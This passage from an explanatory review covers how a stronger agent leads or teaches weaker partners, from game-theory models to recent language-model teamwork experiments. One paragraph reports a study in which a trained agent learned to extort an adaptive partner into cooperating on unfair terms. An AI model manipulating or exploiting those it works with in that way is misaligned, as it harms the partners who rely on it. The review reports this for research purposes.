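A longer memory makes leading slower. Suppose the partner responds to the mix of the expert's last three moves. After one a2 and two a0s, b0 is still its best response, so the expert has to play a2 twice for nothing before the partner switches to b2. Leading now takes six rounds to pay off instead of three. The best route can also change. Compared with earning 40 in every round from the start, the jump loses 95 points and the gradual route 96, so jumping is now slightly better. (Stone and colleagues give 106 for the gradual route because of a small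 arithmetical slip, which does not affect the conclusion.)

Longer memories also make the best route much harder to find. Stone and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Within 30 seconds, their program could handle 60 actions per player with a memory of one move, 18 with a memory of two, and only 4 with a memory of five. They had conjectured a limit on the length of the best route, but then found a matrix with a longer one, in which the expert returns to an action it had already left. The maximum length is still unknown.

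If the partner sometimes moves at random, the expert may need to aim for something other than the highest payoff. In one four-by-four payoff matrix, the highest payoff is 100, when the expert plays a3 and the partner plays b3. The best payoff for a2 is 99, but its average across all the partner's moves is 86.75, compared with 84.5 for a3. If the partner moves at random 30% of the time, a3 is still slightly better. At 40%, a2 is worth 94.1 and a3 only 93.8, so the expert should lead the partner to the payoff of 99 instead. For the same reason, the look-ahead agent in chess preferred positions that its partner was less likely to spoil.

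### When the expert does not know who will follow

Stone and colleagues assume that the expert knows its partner's rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) drops this assumption. A teammate may be a *follower*, which responds to the others' last moves, or a *leader*, which plans ahead and tries to steer the team.

In a team of two, a wrong guess by the expert makes the team lose more points on the way to the best outcome, but the team can still reach it. The same is true in a team of three if the expert mistakes the third member, a leader, for a follower. In a team of four, this mistake can keep the team from ever reaching the best outcome. Agmon and colleagues describe a game in which the expert and an unknown teammate play with two followers. The expert assumes the teammate is also a follower, but it is a leader and makes a different move from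 the one the expert expected. Their combined moves send the two followers into a cycle that neither leader can break, and the team alternates between 1 and 6 points a round, averaging 3.5 instead of 20.

Agmon and colleagues use the term *point of no return* for a position where the wrong choice rules out the best outcome. Their algorithm, REACT, looks for these points and, at each one, chooses the move with the highest expected long-run payoff. It considers the payoff lost along the way only to break ties. In the example, if there is an 80% chance that the teammate is a leader, the move that suits a leader is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 points a round, compared with 6.8 for the move that suits a follower.

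They then tested four-agent teams in 10 million random games with three actions per agent. One teammate's type was unknown. That teammate could be a leader, a follower, a limited follower (which never uses one of its actions) or a contrary follower (which always picks its second-best response). The table shows the number of games in which the team failed to reach the best outcome possible with that teammate. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

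| True type | Assumed leader | Assumed follower | Assumed limited | Assumed contrary | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 88 | 142 | 461 | 88 |
| Follower | 27,618 | 0 | 32,730 | 39,097 | 9,709 |
| Limited follower | 54,072 | 58,990 | 0 | 73,932 | 16,829 |
| Contrary follower | 4,861 | 4,408 | 5,065 | 0 | 3,059 |
| **Average** | 21,638 | 15,872 | 9,484 | 28,373 | 7,421 |

Misjudging the limited follower does the most damage. Misjudging a leader hardly matters, because a leader can help the team recover. In the Wall of Fire and in chess, an expert unsure of its partner did better to overestimate it, but here overestimating is the more dangerous error. Mistaking a follower for a leader spoils about 300 times as many games as the reverse.

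Permanent damage is still rare, occurring in less than 1% of games in the worst case. Agmon and colleagues warn that random games may not be representative, since they offer so many routes that a team can usually find another. REACT improves only modestly on the best fixed assumption. If all four types are equally likely, an expert that always assumes a limited follower fails in 9,484 games on average, compared with 7,421 for REACT, and its average loss per round is about 12% higher than REACT's.

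### A partner that never forgives

All these methods rely on a list of possible partners. One might hope for an expert that needs no list and simply learns what works with anyone. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no such expert exists. They begin with a small game:

| | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 | Partner plays b3 |
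|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert plays a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expert plays a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b1 until the expert plays a2, then switches to the safe option b3 for good. Another plays b2 until the expert plays a1, then also switches to b3 for good. If the expert knew which partner it had, it could earn 2 points every round. Without that knowledge, it has to choose its first move blindly, and a wrong choice limits it to 1 point a round from then on. The highest average it can guarantee with either partner is 1.5 points a round, which it gets by tossing a coin once to choose between a1 and a2 and keeping to the result.

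Observing the partner cannot help, because the move that would reveal its type also does the damage. Such a partner is plausible even in a team. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that an agent might well switch to a safe option if its partner fails to behave as expected at the start.

Their main theorem covers more forgiving partners. Suppose the partner never holds the past against the expert, so that each option has the same long-run payoff whenever the expert commits to it. Even then, no learning method can guarantee to do as well as the best single option. The proof uses a game in which both players choose from N options and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It deals separately with two kinds of expert:

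- **The expert eventually settles on one option.** The partner chooses at random until the expert has almost certainly settled. From then on it would match one particular option, the one the expert was least likely to settle on, and it answers every other option at random.
- **The expert never stops trying other options.** After each switch, the partner chooses at random until the expert has very probably switched again. It would match any option if the expert stayed with it long enough, but the expert nearly always leaves too soon.

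With ten options, both experts end up matching only about one time in ten or two in ten, although a permanent match was possible. An expert can also decide at random which kind to be, which weakens the proof but does not defeat it. Whatever the expert does, some partner exists with which its average payoff falls short by at least about

½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

This is 0.06 with three options and 0.32 with ten, out of a possible 1.

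The proof uses a partner designed around the expert's own algorithm, unlike a real novice. For some experts, no computer program could calculate this partner's moves, so Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a guarantee is possible when both players are ordinary programs. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every partner, but it does not imply that the expert would fail with most of them.

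The underlying difficulty does occur with ordinary learners. Under *fictitious play*, a standard learning rule, a partner responds to everything the expert has done so far. In the small game above, if the expert has played a1 for 100 rounds, it has to play a2 for 101 rounds before this partner switches to b2, and it earns nothing in the meantime. The longer the expert has gone along with a partner's habit, the longer it takes to change it, so no fixed trial period is long enough to show what such a partner would eventually do.

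### Assumptions that make learning possible

Guarantees are possible again if, after a fixed trial period, the average payoff is a good estimate of the long-run payoff, whatever happened before. Loftin and Oliehoek call such partners *flexible*, and existing algorithms learn to do as well with them as the best option on a given list. One of these algorithms works even if the necessary trial period grows, as long as the growth is slow enough. Such guarantees are also possible with partners that respond only to the expert's last few moves. For example, if a partner remembers three moves and the expert keeps repeating an action, the partner shows its lasting response after three rounds.

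Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest considering only partners that have a reason to adapt. A partner that is sure the expert will play a1 gains nothing from a plan to retreat, since always playing b1 is simpler and scores as well. Only a partner that is unsure about the expert has a reason to prepare a different response. Another option is to limit how many levels of reasoning about the expert a partner can use. They did not develop learning methods with guarantees under either assumption. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) later studied the problem for populations of "socially rational" agents.

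### What a partner cannot learn from a demonstration

Teaching and leading address different weaknesses, but neither gives a partner an ability it lacks, such as pulling the top lever. The partner in the payoff matrix can play b2 from the start and only needs a reason to.

An expert cannot change how a novice with a fixed search depth plans, either by teaching or by leading. In the Wall of Fire, the novice already knows where the coins are and what they are worth, so the expert has nothing to teach it. The novice also plans afresh from the current position each time, so it doesn't respond to the expert's past moves. The expert can only work around the limited search depth, for instance by bringing the team to a position from which the novice can see the reward. This is still a kind of leading, but it changes the novice's situation rather than its way of planning. People, by contrast, may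 look further ahead when a task requires it or after hours of practice.

A teacher that wrongly concludes a learner will respond to teaching loses points in every round it teaches. With the payoffs in the two-round example, each demonstration gives up 0.1 points. If the learner cannot pull the good lever, or always repeats its last choice, the teacher never recovers those points.

One demonstration is often enough for the expert to find out whether its partner will learn. The expert needs to know how a learner would react to a successful demonstration. If a learner would have switched and the partner does not, the partner is probably unable or unwilling to use the information. The test is safe in the payoff matrix, where a failed attempt loses 40 points and the pair can go back to a0. But if the partner would retreat permanently, or the pair is near a point of no return, the test is not safe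 and the expert needs to know more about the partner before trying it.

### Experiments with partners that learn

Shi (2025), in *Experience-Based Action Advising for Multi-Agent Teaming*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, reports a case in which an expert improves less experienced teammates. The expert has already mastered every part of the task, and each student has some earlier experience. The method has two phases:

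1. The expert works out what each student can already do and assigns it a suitable part of the task. It treats this as a lever problem, in which it has to try different assignments to find out which is best.
2. The expert advises each student on its actions while the student goes on learning from the team's reward.

Shi tested this in grid worlds with two or three agents and in *Overcooked* with three. Teams learned faster than they did without advice or with earlier teaching methods that ignored what students already knew. This supports matching the lesson to the learner, but only under favourable conditions. The students could learn, and work on action advice usually assumes that students always follow it. An ad hoc partner may not learn or follow advice.

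*You Only Align Once* (2026) tests influence without that kind of control. Teams of five language models play the Red-Black Game, in which players choose whether to cooperate. In test situations outside the training data, teams of unmodified models cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one member with a model trained to cooperate raised this to 62.2%, and adding more such members raised it to as much as 95.6%. If the figure counts all five members' choices equally, one member that always cooperated would by itself raise it only to about 40%, so the others must have cooperated more too.

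The unmodified models were less cooperative but not necessarily less capable, so this is evidence for leading, not for teaching a skill. Greater general ability was not enough to lead well. Kimi-K2 had less influence than a smaller model trained on data it had supplied, even when Kimi-K2 was instructed to cooperate.

An agent can also exploit a partner's readiness to adapt. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies games in which the players' interests only partly coincide. The researchers first trained an agent with many different partners, so that it learned to adapt to each one during a game. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards more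 cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect.

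## How well do language models work with weaker partners?

In the grid games, checkers and chess, an expert could influence its partner only through its moves. Language models can also describe what they see, explain a plan and ask questions. A strong model could use these abilities to learn what its partner can do and then give it suitable instructions. In recent experiments, strong models often did not do this well, and some weak partners could not carry out even good instructions.

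### Two halves of a maze

In the maze task of *The Collaboration Gap*, published in November 2025, two models look for a route through a six-by-six maze. Each model receives a text map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The models can write whatever they like, but both must agree on each move. After at most 50 turns, a third model reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. The pair's score shows how much of the way that route covers:

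score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position on the agreed route. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that gets no closer scores 0.

Each of 32 models first worked alone with both partial maps, then with a copy of itself. Nearly all scored lower in pairs, although the available information was the same. Two copies of Grok-3, for example, misunderstood each other because one wrote coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The mistake was hard to notice because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order.

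The researchers also paired o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. On an eight-step route, these averages correspond to stopping about two and three steps short of the goal. The margins of error are 0.04 and 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Pairing o3 with a weaker model generally gave lower scores than pairing it with a copy of itself, even though o3 could reject any bad move.

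Sample conversations suggest why it matters which model speaks first. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed the next steps. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, it explained the map symbols but didn't propose a way to exchange information or clearly give its starting position. In one such conversation, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still suggested coordinates, but it looked for the next good step instead of trying to reconstruct the whole map.

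When o3 copies a weaker model's style, it may limit the pair's performance, as an expert does in the payoff matrix game when it adapts to its partner's habit. GPT-4.1-mini also adopts conventions that o3 introduces, so o3 can lead by speaking first.

To test how much a good opening helps, the researchers let o3 start a conversation with a weak model, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weak model. A single message from o3 substantially improved the result for both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have given the solution away. Its message mainly settled how to describe positions, which made the task easier for the weak models.

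The reverse order worked less well. When o3 replaced one of two weak models partway through a conversation, it helped less the longer the two had already talked. The researchers suspect that o3 again imitated the style of the existing conversation.

Differences in how models communicate can also make a pair do worse, whether or not one model is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini are both weak in this task, yet each did better with a copy of itself than the two did together. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from its own family.

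### A strong adviser cannot replace a capable operator

Newer models have similar difficulties in another task. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which two players defuse a bomb. Only the operator ("Defuser" in the game) can see and handle the bomb, and only the adviser ("Expert") has the manual. Each bomb has one or more puzzles, such as choosing which wire to cut. The players lose after three mistakes or when time runs out.

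The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and InternVL 3.5, most of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. When each model worked in real time with a copy of itself, it defused none of the ten bombs, which had three or four puzzles each. Ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 of the same bombs, but the people spoke to each other, while the models exchanged text.

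Parekh and colleagues compared mixed pairs on bombs with a single puzzle, and stopped the clock while the models were writing. Each pair attempted 110 bombs, ten for each of eleven kinds of puzzle. The table shows the percentage each pair defused.

| Operator | Adviser: Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 | InternVL 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
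| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 11.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 12.7 |

Strong advisers did not improve results when InternVL was the operator. The pair defused 14 bombs with a copy of InternVL as adviser, 12 with Sonnet, 7 with Gemini and 7 with GPT-5.2. The difference between 14 and 7 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the stronger advisers may not have done any harm. Qwen did somewhat better with Sonnet's advice, but still far worse than the strong operators. Average success varied by 22.6 percentage points between operators and by 12.5 between advisers, so the operator's ability mattered more overall.

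InternVL often could not carry out correct instructions. The operator acts by choosing one of the labels shown on parts of the bomb, and in 28.4% of its attempts to handle a puzzle, InternVL chose a label that did not exist. In a separate test with direct instructions such as "click on the green button", it found the right label only 53.7% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-5.2, Sonnet and Gemini. Explanations during the game cannot give InternVL this ability, just as they cannot enable the learner to pull the top lever.

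An adviser also adds a chance of misunderstanding. When Parekh and colleagues gave single models both the bomb and the manual, Qwen defused 24.5% of the bombs, about twice the 12.7% it averaged as an operator with an adviser. Gemini was the exception and did worse alone. Some puzzles show unusual symbols, and models often describe the same one differently. For instance, Gemini and GPT-5.2 call one symbol a smiley face, while Qwen calls it a magnet.

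Two things make the scores harder to interpret. The models partly knew the game already, since single models without the manual still defused an average of 16.9%. Parekh and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), because the game runs in real time and long reasoning would take too long. The same models might do better if the clock were paused while they reasoned at greater length.

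### Guidance that the weaker model cannot use

In the Wall of Fire, a novice paired with an oblivious expert earned less than two novices did. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for language models in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They used two strong models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two very small ones, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, all from 2024. A guide model wrote an outline, and a solver model worked out the details and gave the answer. The table shows the percentage of 50 school mathematics problems and 50 short programming problems that the solver got right.

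| Solver | Task | Guided by its own copy | Guided by GPT-4o | Guided by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mathematics | 58 | 46 | 48 |
| Qwen | Programming | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Llama | Mathematics | 46 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama | Programming | 54 | 50 | 54 |

The mixed pairs solved 45% of the mathematics problems on average, and the weak pairs solved 52%. For programming, the averages were 36.5% and 40%. In a third task, planning delivery routes, the mixed pairs scored 65.0% and the weak pairs 69.3%.

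Wang and colleagues conclude that complex guidance overloads weak models, but the samples are too small to show that strong guides do harm. If all the runs were independent, the difference of 7 points in mathematics would be about 1.1 standard errors, and the difference of 3.5 points in programming about 0.6. The lack of any overall benefit is more striking, because two strong models solved 79% of the problems in both tasks.

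Wang and colleagues propose that the guide should first judge how well the solver has understood the problem. Their method works as follows:

1. The solver receives the problem, along with up to three similar problems from a store of earlier successes, and writes an answer.
2. A program calculates a score for the answer, which Wang and colleagues call *understanding entropy*. A varied vocabulary, words such as "maybe" and a lack of structure raise the score. Coherent reasoning and relevance to the problem lower it.
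3. The guide adjusts its help to the score. Up to 2.0, it only checks and corrects the answer. Between 2.0 and 3.5, it suggests an approach, and above 3.5 it breaks the problem into small steps.
4. The solver tries again until the guide accepts an answer or the rounds run out. The system stores successful solutions for later problems.

With this method, the mixed pairs' average in mathematics rose from 45% to 64%, and to 69% with the stored examples. In route planning, it rose from 65.0% to 71.6%, and to 81.3% with the examples. In programming, it rose from 36.5% to 43.5%, and to 46% with the examples, but telling the solver to reason step by step also achieved 43.5%.

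The improvement may come mostly from the guide checking every answer and giving the solver more attempts, rather than from measuring understanding. Both would help even if the guidance never changed. A fair comparison would keep the checks and the number of attempts the same and vary only whether the guidance depends on the score. The baseline is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe it as weak models working alone, but its figures are identical to the mixed pairs' figures in the first experiment.

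The score reflects how an answer is written more than whether it is right, so a confident mistake can look like good understanding. The thresholds also fall by 0.2 in each later round, up to a total of 0.6. Wang and colleagues intend this to reduce the help as the solver improves, but it increases the help given for an unchanged score. For example, a score of 1.8 brings only a check in the first round, when the lower threshold is 2.0, but brings more help in the third round, when that threshold is 1.6.

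### Training a strong model on answers it writes with a weak one

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) train a model to be easier to work with, so it does not have to estimate its partner's understanding later. The idea comes from the chess team games, in which a strong program trained by playing alongside a weak one.

Developers often train models to reason by having them write solutions, checking the final answers with a program and reinforcing the choices that led to correct answers. This procedure doesn't reward reasoning that others can follow. Jiao and colleagues give the example of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, which plans its moves in puzzle games in its own algebraic shorthand.

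*Tandem* training changes who writes the solutions:

1. The expert (the "senior") and the novice (the "junior") start as identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a fairly small model. Only the expert learns, so it gradually becomes the stronger of the two.
2. The two write one solution together. At the start of each new word, a coin toss decides which of them writes it. Both see everything written so far.
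3. A program gives the joint solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The pair writes eight solutions to each problem. Training compares each solution's reward with the average of the eight, then makes the expert's word choices more likely in the better solutions and less likely in the worse ones.

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct solutions are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below, so each correct solution has three times as much influence as each wrong one. If the expert uses shorthand that the novice continues badly, the joint solutions fail more often, so the expert learns to avoid the shorthand.

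The coin toss for switching happens at each new word rather than at the end of each sentence, because the expert could avoid full stops and write the whole solution itself, but it cannot avoid new words without writing nonsense. Formulas can run long without a new word, so there is also a coin toss after 32 tokens without one.

Jiao and colleagues tested the expert on four sets of mathematics problems: the American competitions AMC and AIME, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The expert either worked alone or took turns with the novice, each writing one step of the reasoning at a time. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct, averaged over the four sets.

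| Training | Expert alone | Alternating with the novice | Share of solo performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for differing from the novice | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training did not measurably reduce the expert's solo performance. The expert scored 0.7 points lower on its own after tandem training than after ordinary training, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Tandem training took more computing time because both models have to run at every step. Reaching the best version took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8, even though it needed only 120 steps instead of 200.

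Keeping 99.8% of solo performance rather than 94.3% means solving 2.3 more problems per hundred. On three of the four sets combined, the advantage was 1.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01 in a one-sided test). The share of solo performance kept can mislead. With the penalty for differing from the novice, the expert kept 98.0%, but only because it had become weaker, and the pair solved fewer problems than any other pair in the comparison.

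Jiao and colleagues also measured how well the novice could predict the expert's writing. On average, the novice found the tandem-trained expert's text 8.6% less surprising than the other expert's. The tandem-trained expert used more phrases that link one step to the next, while the other used more headings and bold labels. They point out that success after a handover does not prove that the novice understands the reasoning, because the novice may work out parts of the problem independently or the expert may correct its mistakes.

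The expert was tested with the same novice it trained with, which is an earlier version of itself. In chess, programs designed for one weak partner failed with another that made different mistakes, so a tandem-trained model might not work as well with people or unrelated models. Jiao and colleagues suggest training with a varied pool of novices. The expert does just as well alone on these problems, so the method is useful where a weaker partner has to take part or needs to follow the reasoning.

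### When to act and when to hand over

A strong agent can also decide how much of the task to give its partner. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a model and a person each control one figure in a five-by-five maze, and the game ends when either figure reaches the target. Only one figure can move per turn, and the pair has ten turns. On each turn, the model can move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

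Li and colleagues varied who had the shorter route to the target. The prompt did not include the distances, so the model had to work them out from the map. The table shows how often each model completed similar mazes alone and how often it let the person move first, based on 40 games for each starting position.

| Model | Completed alone | Person's route two moves longer | Equal routes | Person's route two moves shorter |
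|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone usually handed over to the person when the person was closer, and otherwise nearly always acted themselves. Command R, by contrast, handed over more often when the routes were equally long than when the person's was shorter. The share of moves a person makes is therefore a poor measure of teamwork, because a model may hand over either to use the person's advantage or because it cannot find the way itself.

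A wrong choice does little harm in this maze. If the person is five moves from the target and the model is seven moves away, the model can still get there within ten turns. GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen completed every game, even though they took the first move themselves in 17.5% of the games in which the person was closer.

When the models let their partner move first, they always suggested a direction. This makes sense here because only the model can see the whole maze, but it would be less useful with a partner who had information the model lacked.

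The results come from one simple task, and the only human players were four of the study's authors. Command R dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2026, so the difference between them may come from something other than their ability to solve mazes. The person's advantage also came from position rather than skill. A model that can count steps on a map may still fail to notice that its partner plans badly or cannot carry out an instruction.

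### Is a wrong estimate of the partner to blame?

As in the earlier teams, a good plan is of little use to a mixed pair of language models if the weaker partner cannot carry out its part. But it is less clear why mixed pairs do badly. In the Wall of Fire, Jin and colleagues held each player's ability constant and changed only what the expert assumed about the novice. The language-model experiments instead changed the partner, the order of speaking, the guidance, the training or the starting positions. When a mixed pair did badly, the strong model may have overrated its partner, the partner may have misread the task, or the two may have used words differently.

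A more direct test would keep the same two models and task but vary what the strong model is told about its partner: that it is weak, that it is strong (which is false), or nothing. If the pair did better when the strong model had the correct information, a wrong estimate of the partner's ability would be at least part of the problem.

Mu and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA models on a narrow grid comes closer to this, because an agent's success with the same partner depended on what it assumed about that partner. But the agents differed only in how they reasoned about each other, not in general ability.

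Language should make wrong estimates easier to correct, because a strong model can ask its partner to describe what it sees or repeat an instruction. But the model must first notice that something is unclear. Parekh and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about the bomb game. Given pictures of the bomb, the models recognised the ambiguity in only 7.3% of the questions that could refer to several parts, and the best model did so in 12.1%. Given the manual and a description of the bomb, they recognised missing information 46.6% of the time.

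Mistakes did not reliably make the models change their approach either. On the single-puzzle bombs, the most common event after a first mistake was a second one. This resembles the oblivious expert that keeps stepping into the fire, but Parekh and colleagues could not tell whether the models ignored the mistake or noticed it and found no better approach.

Some models ask or object when it matters. Sonnet was more likely than the others to withhold instructions and ask for clarification. In one conversation from *The Collaboration Gap*, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move that Grok-3-mini had proposed. Grok-3-mini recognised the confusion, compared the two maps again and asked whether its partner agreed. Gemini corrected its mistake, and the pair continued. Such an exchange can correct a false belief about the maze, but it could not have enabled InternVL to find the right label on the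 bomb.
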